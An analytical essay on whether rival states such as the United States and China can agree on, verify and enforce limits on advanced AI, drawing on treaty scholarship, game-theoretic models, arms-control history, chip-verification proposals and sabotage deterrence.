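In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) shows how people can agree without resolving their deepest differences. Judges who disagree about justice still have to decide cases together, and they often agree on who should win, and on a narrow reason for it, without settling which general theory is right. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Similarly, one person may support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, another because species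 keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles. Sunstein is more interested in how people can agree on particular cases despite disagreeing about principles. He notes that people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion, so agreement on a principle may settle little. He quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said that there were good arguments for opposite answers, and that people asked to rank crimes by seriousness would produce different lists. Two governments could similarly start from safety tests that companies already run, without first agreeing on what makes an AI system safe.

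Sunstein thinks it shows respect to leave other people's basic beliefs alone when judges can decide a case without them. If a treaty said nothing about democracy, a one-party state would not have to condemn itself, and a liberal state would not have to approve of the party. But judges work inside a legal system that they all accept, and the losing side has to obey. Sunstein's argument is good evidence that states can reach an agreement without sharing basic values, but weaker evidence that they will keep it when no court or police force can enforce it.

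In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend incompletely theorised agreements in AI policy where the underlying dispute is intractable and the practical need is urgent. They are concerned with two groups of researchers, one worried mainly about present harms and the other about more advanced future systems, rather than with rival states. Both groups could support rules against AI-enabled disinformation, for example. Most of these researchers probably have similar political values, so their cooperation would be weak evidence that the United States and China could cooperate.

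The paper's warnings apply more easily to states. Parties that have not examined their differences don't know which new development in AI will split them. They may also stop discussing a disagreement they could have resolved. Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement and leads to no action. They recommend naming a concrete policy instead, such as certification with specified tests.

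They count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights among the achievements of incompletely theorised agreement, but it is a poor model for what they recommend. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 with 48 votes in favour and eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia. It is a non-binding list of general principles, and governments have disagreed ever since about what many of them require.

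In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a more recent study, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) looked for agreement among very different states in 327 documents on AI from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. The United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20. The researchers coded the documents by theme with the help of a language model and checked the results by hand. All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality. The bodies chose different methods, which Turobov and colleagues regard as "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can do the same job. To reduce bias in AI systems, for instance, APEC uses supervised trials of new rules and products, while the African Union wants training data that represents Africans.

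The study shows that governments can choose the same problems to work on without sharing one set of ideals, but its evidence consists of policy documents and press releases, so it doesn't show that their policies have the same results. Some of the differences also go beyond method. The African Union wants control over African data and APEC wants data to cross borders freely, and a country can't fully do both. Turobov and colleagues themselves see data as a proxy for competing visions of what AI is for. The ten themes are also mostly about development and inclusion, on which governments can agree without giving up any military or technological advantage.

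### When the disagreement is about concepts

Governments may also fail to agree because they mean different things by the same words. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) argues that people underrate this problem when they blame the lack of international action on different values and interests. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, some to mean future systems beyond human ability, and some to mean ordinary machine-learning programs. They also disagree about how much AI will change and how soon. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest effect over decades, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects rapid change in almost every part of society. Both men work in the United States, so a difference between American and Chinese values does not explain their disagreement.

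The problem of definition seems easier to solve than the article suggests. Governments on several continents signed the Council of Europe's convention, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models, so a training limit would need a narrower one, but negotiators could base it on the amount of computation used. The same governments still exempted national defence, which suggests that their interests were a harder obstacle than the definition.

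"Safety" is a more difficult term. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". American engineers usually use "safety" to mean that a model should not help someone make a weapon or escape human control. Two delegations could sign a promise to test models for safety with different tests in mind. Better translation would reveal the misunderstanding, but it would not remove the disagreement about censorship.

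Negotiators can separate these problems by describing a particular case in words that both sides accept. Here is how that might work for common safety tests before release:

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A word | One side means tests for dangerous abilities, and the other also means tests for forbidden political content | List every test by name |
| A forecast | One side expects dangerous systems in two years, and the other in twenty | Agree now on rules that apply once a test finds a specified ability |
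| A value | A model refuses to discuss a massacre, which one side counts as a failure and the other as a pass | Leave that test out, or bargain over it |

The same applies to the dispute over the propaganda office. The liberal state and the party state can agree that the accounts are fake, that a machine wrote the posts and that officials ordered them. If they still disagree about whether anyone did wrong, no definition of AI will settle the dispute.

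## Whether states can check each other's compliance

A government that can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement doesn't have to trust the rival. Rivals need evidence of compliance, whereas allies can rely partly on what they know of each other's beliefs.

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance could not say in an interview whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too (cited in AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust if it set common warning signs and enforceable brakes.

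In the earlier stag hunt, a government that expected its rival to destroy its way of life had to be about 92% sure that the rival would hold back before it would do the same. It might become that sure by counting the rival's chips, though it could hardly do so by trusting the rival's intentions. A count covers only what the rival has done so far, so verification has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

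Verification is also limited to things that leave evidence. Inspectors might establish that the propaganda office used a model to create fake citizens, but not whether the ban was meant to cover that office.

### How quickly a breach has to come to light

In the repeated game, each state learned of a breach after one year. Suppose instead that a breach stays hidden for *L* years. The cheater gets *T* in each of those years and *P* in every later year, which is worth

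*T*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*) + *δ*ᴸ*P*/(1 − *δ*).

Keeping the limit is still worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). A state therefore does at least as well by keeping it if

*δ*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The table shows the lowest discount factor at which a state keeps to the limit, with *R* = 3 and *P* = 1 as before. The six-month row assumes that payoffs arrive evenly through the year.

| Time before the other side finds out | Racing alone yields 5 | Racing alone yields 20 |
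|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 years | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The government with an effective discount factor of about 0.86 would keep the limit in the middle column even if detecting a breach took four years. It broke the limit when racing alone yielded 20, but it would keep the limit in that case too if a breach were detected within about eight months. Faster detection can therefore have the same effect as the moral reasons for keeping a promise that the previous section added to this calculation.

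Detection can also be unreliable. If inspectors have a chance *q* of noticing a continuing breach each year, a state keeps the limit if

*δq*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*T* − *R*).

With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11% chance of detecting a breach is enough to deter it when racing alone yields 5, but the chance has to be 94% when racing alone yields 20. Rough monitoring is therefore good enough for agreements that leave little to gain by cheating. If a breach could bring a decisive lead, the other side has to be almost certain to detect it in time to respond.

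### What there is to check

AI is easier to check than most software because frontier systems need so much hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that states can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

States could begin physical inspections of AI chips immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Verifiers might later be able to estimate where new chips are from how long the chips take to answer servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. The first count would still be difficult, because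 outsiders have only rough estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

Counting chips is not enough to check compliance with a rule on training, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. War on the Rocks describes a demanding test case in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. The scenario assumes that both want to avoid strategic surprise and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

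One way to check such a rule is compute accounting. A data centre with 50,000 chips can supply 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its owner can show that 35 million went on permitted work, and a forbidden training run would take 20 million, the centre can't have done the run that month. The verifier doesn't need to know how the remaining million were used, but it must apply the same reasoning to all the other data centres together.

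Scher and Thiergart identify three problems with testing models before release: the verifier has to know that it is testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure how dangerous the model is. Better verification can solve only the first two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could confirm that a model scored below an agreed level without knowing whether that level was safe.

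Governments also have limited access to AI laboratories in their own countries. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed such a role in the United States, with access like an employee's, but American regulation does not require it. Governments would find it hard to vouch to a rival for work they can't observe themselves.

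Incident reporting is difficult to verify because an absence of reports can mean either that no incidents happened or that nobody reported them. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Bessent did not explain how the proposed notification system would work when he announced it in September. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the leading companies in both countries do not supply the information the system needs. In China, several agencies share the oversight of AI, and some lack technical expertise. America's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

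### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could check each other's compliance. The researchers say that negotiators first have to turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check. The paper then discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

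The methods in the earlier technical reports fit roughly under these headings. Oversight relies on people, proof relies on records that a verifier can test, and infrastructure relies on equipment in data centres. The categories overlap because a proof may need special equipment to produce its records.

| Approach | Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Site inspections | How many chips a declared data centre holds | Possible now if states allow access |
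| Oversight | Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Whether employees know of a breach | Close to ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Oversight | Intelligence work and satellites | The broad pattern of construction and power supply | In use, but unreliable for showing what the chips compute |
| Proof | Running a sample of declared work again | Whether the chips did what their owner declared | In pilot tests, with technical problems unsolved |
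| Proof | Confidential computing, in which chips process data that outsiders can't read | Which approved code or model ran | On some leading chips, but perhaps not secure enough against states |
| Infrastructure | Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Months to a few years for early versions |
| Infrastructure | Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
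| Infrastructure | New security features in chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Several years, as new chips have to replace old ones |

Estimates of how long it would take to develop verification equipment differ, partly because building a device is quicker than securing it against a foreign intelligence service. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect that one version of a secure processor attached to existing AI chips would take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain unreliable until research makes substantial progress. They propose combining several largely independent methods, so that one could detect a breach that another missed.

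Some research on verification has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that reruns declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Its pilot is also far smaller than the tens of thousands of chips that Harack and colleagues say the largest models required in 2025. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing similar methods on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes.

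Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of the full cost. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest, as an illustration only, that two sets of protective hardware instead of one might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. The cost matters because cheaper monitoring can make a longer pause worthwhile, as in Gan's example.

### When inspection reveals too much

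Even a method that works can be unacceptable to the state under inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could often save them money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a state could remove the doubt by letting inspectors in.

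In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each period the first state can pay *k* for a chance *λ* of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt fails, the other state notices it with probability *τ*. Under a deal that relies on spies and satellites, the first state won't cheat if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

*S* is what the deal saves the two sides compared with an arms race or war, and *G* is what the weapon would add to the cheater's position. The left side is the most the cheater can lose when its attempt is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the other state notices the work. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. A more tempting weapon therefore requires a higher *τ*.

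If spies and satellites can't reach that level, the first state can raise *τ* by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may also learn where its defences are weak. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more from using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces than from keeping the deal. Suppose the deal needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation, but any inspection that achieves more than 40% exposes too much. No level of inspection then satisfies both states, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

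In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strongly the prospect of a decisive lead tempted states to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the honest state would see a breach at once and could respond as quickly as it could have without a deal. The deal would leave it no less safe and would save both sides money. This argument is less convincing if the honest state has meanwhile dispersed its researchers or sold its chips, since it would then respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

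Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations:

- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.
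- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.
- During the Cold War, satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. Mobile missiles were harder to track. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty of 1987 allowed narrower ones, with a sensor at a factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of others.

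These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending was due to fear of inspection. Fearon blames hard bargaining for much of the early nuclear arms race, while Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report that already considered what inspections would reveal about American forces. Both explanations could be right, since a government that hopes for better terms later has little reason to accept risky inspections now.

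A frontier data centre, like a battleship, is large and hard to hide. But a battleship has only a military purpose, while the same AI chips can serve a hospital or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to restrain military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses.

A country's political system also affects how much an inspection might reveal. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less risky for a state with a free press and privately owned sites than for one whose government conceals its affairs. A one-party state may monitor its critics with systems that run on the same chips as its other AI work, and it would not want a liberal rival to see those systems. States don't need common values to verify an agreement, but different political systems can make verification harder for them to accept.

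### Checks that keep secrets

Engineers hope to escape this problem by letting a state prove that it complied without revealing much else. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in the relevant data centres and keep it under continuous monitoring.
2. While a data centre works, its chips or network equipment produce cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
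3. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre that the two states have built and secured together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings, then test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Both states see the result, but the verifier never sees the model or the data.

A check on a training limit might show only that no run exceeded the agreed size. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the chance of detecting a violation while giving the other side little information it could exploit, as the sensor at the missile factory did. It would also avoid a danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's progress.

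The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also test random samples from the factory. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 faulty devices. These methods would take years of close technical cooperation, though neither side would have to trust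 the other.

The neutral data centre would be harder to accept. Coe and Vaynman note that states can avoid the dilemma by using an outside monitor, but only if both believe that it is impartial and that the rival can't penetrate it. A data centre that handled both countries' most valuable models would have to meet much the same conditions. The procedure also begins with a physical inspection, which reveals a data centre's location and layout. A state might tolerate this at a commercial site that already has thousands of customers, but would be much less likely to at a military one.

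*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with the right preparation, AI verification need not be harder than the problems states managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and setting up an early verification system whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the will. Privacy-preserving checks could therefore ease Coe and Vaynman's problem considerably for commercial AI, but nobody has yet shown that they work between rival states.

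### Which agreements states could verify now

An incident channel needs little verification, because a state that stays silent doesn't gain much of a lead, though it may leave the other exposed. The channel depends most on each government getting reports from its own companies. States can also exchange testing methods now, because each can try the methods on its own models. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

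States can partly verify shared tests of AI models. Foreign observers could watch a test today if companies let them in. To confirm that a company then released the model that was tested, without exposing the model, states would need confidential computing that can withstand attacks by a state.

Some prohibited uses of AI are easier to check than others. Outsiders can look for posts by fake citizens because the posts are public, but they might need a data centre's records to show which model wrote them. Harack and colleagues think states could verify few rules on AI-enabled weapons now, and only somewhat more after five years of serious effort. The understanding between the United States and China that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions therefore depends mostly on each government's word.

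The technical reports seem to disagree most about training limits. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. They differ mostly over access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors in data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that would be acceptable even at very sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that rivals usually refuse such intrusive access, so Harack and colleagues' estimate is the safer guide unless a serious accident makes both governments more willing to open their data centres.

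If the methods were in place, they would probably be fast enough. The training runs Baker and colleagues have in mind use thousands of chips for several months. Reliable checks every three months could expose such a run well within the eight months the earlier calculation allowed, even when racing alone yielded 20. But the five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate start only when governments make a serious effort, and a few pilot projects do not yet amount to one.

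## Who enforces an agreement when there is no world government

When a government discovers that a rival has broken an agreement, it has to decide how to respond. The management school of treaty scholars thinks most breaches are honest failures, which states should sort out by consulting and helping each other. The enforcement school thinks that agreements that demand a lot of states hold only if those states expect punishment for breaking them.

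### Help or punishment

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known case for management in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). In an earlier article, *On Compliance* (1993), they give three reasons for expecting states to keep most of their promises. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of recalculating their interests each time. States sign only what suits them, and long negotiations change what they think suits them. Governments also feel that treaties bind them.

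When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is usually one of these:

- **Ambiguity:** The text does not settle the case. In the 1980s, Pentagon lawyers checked every test of President Reagan's planned missile defences against the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM), but they used classified rules that no Soviet lawyer had seen.
- **Incapacity:** Any government can stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. To cut sulphur dioxide, it needs laws, experts and money, and power companies and drivers have to change what they do.
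- **Delay:** Economic and environmental treaties often require changes that take years, so a state can miss a target while it is still moving towards it.

An AI agreement could run into all of these problems. A training limit might not say whether further training of an old model counts as a new run. A government might not know what its own companies are doing, and it would need time to register their chips. Punishment would do little to solve these problems. The management school recommends better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

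Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply overall. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat their claim that states tend to comply as a working assumption, chosen because it directs attention to remedies other than sanctions.

One of their own examples suggests that patience can be risky. The ABM treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the American silence had contributed to that decision.

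Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give the main statement of the enforcement school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agree that states keep most of their treaties, but they think this is because most treaties are shallow. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. Its orchestras still play no more wrong notes than those in a neighbouring district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have chosen easier music.

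One model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them by the same amount. As the proposed cut gets deeper, the gain from secretly keeping tariffs up grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period trade war can protect a cut of 5%. Even the threat of a permanent trade war protects a cut of only about 37%. The punishment must leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, but it doesn't have to match the harm to the victim.

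Downs and colleagues find some support in the history of trade for the idea that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. Under the trade rules in force from 1948, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and governments authorised retaliation only once. When states agreed to much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated treaties, because many of the same states strengthened enforcement as they asked more of each other.

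The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 gives some support to both schools. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons instead of the permitted 33,000, but American officials relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. That was arguably a dispute about wording. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, which technical help would not have prevented. One of its cruisers was 20% heavier than announced.

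### What compliance figures can show

If states sign only the treaties they already mean to keep, high compliance is weak evidence that treaties change behaviour. Researchers call this a selection problem. The best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

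Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, uses yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, accounted for differences in the countries' economic circumstances and still found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

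But countries had changed their behaviour before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% around four years before signature, partly because the IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that also accounts for unobserved causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In her results, the treaty made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

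Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply to von Stein that a treaty can attract states that intend to comply and still restrain them when they are later tempted to break it. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One of its variables equals one only for countries that have already signed, so it predicts signature perfectly, which prevents the method from producing reliable estimates. They instead compared countries that signed with very similar ones that did not. In the year after signature, restrictions were 24 percentage points less likely in the countries that signed, with a range of uncertainty from 4 to 43 points.

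This method can't rule out hidden differences between the countries either. The treaty probably had some effect of its own, but one much smaller than the raw gap of 50 points. The stakes were also much lower than in a race for advanced AI. Perfect compliance with an AI incident channel would be almost no evidence that the same governments would keep a limit on training.

However, selection can help negotiators. Von Stein suggests that the effort of qualifying for Article VIII kept out governments that did not mean to comply. Rivals could similarly require each other to open some data centres to inspection before an AI agreement takes effect. A government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from this. But such a test reveals only what the present government intends. Warren and co-authors find that a shift to the left or right in a country's government affects whether the country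 complies with agreements such as Article VIII.

### What a strong state can do about a breach

A sanction-capable state has several ways to punish a breach, all of which cost it something.

| Measure | Cost to the state that uses it | When the threat is credible |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Whatever restraint the violator was still showing | Usually, since few states want to hold back alone |
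| Damage to the violator's reputation | Very little, apart from revealing how it found out | When others believe the charge and the violator still needs their cooperation |
| Trade measures | Lost exports and dearer imports | When it can trade elsewhere, or its law makes retaliation automatic |
| Technology export controls | Lost sales, and a rival that learns to do without | When the rival can't soon replace the technology and other suppliers join in |
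| Collective measures | Its share of the losses, and concessions to hold the coalition together | When no member has a veto and none can profit by breaking ranks |
| Sabotage or force | Retaliation, possibly war | Against a weak state, or when the danger seems worse than war |

When one of two states breaks an agreement, the simplest response is for the other to stop complying too. In a treaty with many members, this also hurts those that have complied, so governments may prefer a penalty aimed at the violator. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade measures to pressure states outside it.

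Trade measures can fail because they hurt the state that imposes them. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union. The Soviets bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead, and American farmers complained about lost business. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

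A penalty deters a breach if

*qF* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* is what the penalty costs the violator, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. Suppose that the party state could gain 6 by secretly exceeding the training limit, that the liberal state has an 80% chance of noticing, and that it threatens chip restrictions that would cost the party state 10. The expected penalty is 8, which is enough.

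The penalty deters only if the liberal state would carry it out. If chip restrictions cost the liberal state's own companies 2, and bringing the party state back into compliance is worth 5 to the liberal state, it has good reason to impose them. Suppose a stricter limit then raises the party state's gain from cheating to 9. Chip restrictions no longer deter a breach, so the liberal state threatens a full trade embargo, which would cost the party state 15. If the party state were sure that the liberal state would follow through, the expected penalty would be 12. But the embargo would cost the liberal state 7, more than the 5 it gains from compliance. If the party state sees a 50% chance that the liberal state will back down, the expected penalty falls to 6, and the embargo threat deters less than the threat of chip restrictions did.

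A government can make a threat of severe penalties more believable by writing them into law, or by convincing its rival that other states are watching to see whether it backs down. The liberal state may also value a stricter agreement more, and so accept greater losses to restore it. Even so, the party state has to believe that the liberal state is both able and willing to carry out the threat, and the willingness is harder to believe when severe penalties would also hurt the liberal state.

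### Chip controls as leverage and as grievance

The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they could threaten to withhold them from a state that breaks an AI agreement. The size of the penalty is the difference between how the state fares after a breach and how it would have fared if it had complied. If China can't buy the best chips whether it complies or not, a threat to withhold them gives it no additional reason to comply.

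The United States began broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022, when there was no AI agreement to enforce. To use these controls as a penalty, it would first have to relax them in return for compliance and be ready to restore them after a breach. China would have to believe that the United States would do both. American policy in 2025 may have made this harder to believe. In April the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government reversed course, and the Commerce Secretary linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare earths.

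Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They had reason to expect that Washington would use any dependence on American chips against them again. Each new restriction gives China another grievance and another reason to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the less the next restriction hurts it.

Chip controls also work slowly. They stop new deliveries, but a state can finish a forbidden training run on chips it already has. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a customer's remote access within hours. The American restrictions of November 2026 applied to this kind of access. If China agreed to rent some of its computing power abroad instead of buying the chips, other states could penalize a violation more quickly. For the same reason, Beijing would be reluctant to rely on rented chips for anything important.

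### A treaty run by the two strongest powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with much stronger enforcement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council running the agreement. They would persuade other states to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused.

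Measures against violators include export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, economic sanctions, and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. The draft doesn't let states stay outside, because a halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

The penalties could work against most countries. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in computing power outside a monitored site. Few countries could build a frontier system if both powers refused to supply them, and neither power would have to worry about the other supplying them instead. The penalized countries might see this as two nuclear powers protecting their own lead. Chayes and Chayes raise a similar concern when they question the legitimacy of sanctions that only major powers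 can impose.

The draft would be harder to enforce against its two leading members. It supports their independent efforts to check on each other, so either would probably notice a breach by the other. But the council could hardly punish one of the two states that run it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, describe a form of enforcement that needs no council or treaty. They argue that a state would act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It could spy on the project, secretly corrupt the training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. If every leading state expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance. They call the result mutual assured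 AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

Unlike other penalties, sabotage takes away the gain from cheating as well as punishing the cheater. If racing alone would bring a payoff of 20, and a rival has an 80% chance of wrecking the project, the expected gain falls to 4. The threat also doesn't require shared values, because each state only needs to fear domination by the other.

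Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that a missile launch is easy to see, while a government may not know how close a rival is to a dangerous system and can't be sure that sabotage would succeed. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would have to act early, because if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a rival that waited for proof might have no time to respond.

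In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Adam Khoja and Dan Hendrycks argue that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines, as it did in the Cold War. That is true of threats to retaliate, because the victim knows it has been attacked. But to carry out a threat against an AI project, a government would have to attack a nuclear-armed state because of what its engineers might soon achieve. That could start a war, so the rival may not believe the threat. If it did, it might move its work to hidden sites, which would make verification harder.

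Sabotaging a harmless project by mistake would also be dangerous. The false intelligence report that nearly led to a war in the spring of 2026 shows how little time governments may have to check what they believe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, but neither measure would prevent such a mistake. Declared training runs and agreed limits would help more, because both sides would have a visible limit set well below the point of danger. Sabotage is therefore more credible as a last resort under an agreement than as a substitute for one.

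### When the violator is one of the two

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, most of the institutions that might punish it could do little. Either country could veto a Security Council resolution. The WTO has stronger enforcement, but its most powerful member, the United States, weakened it by blocking the appointment of new judges to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now block the ruling by appealing, because the appeal can't be heard.

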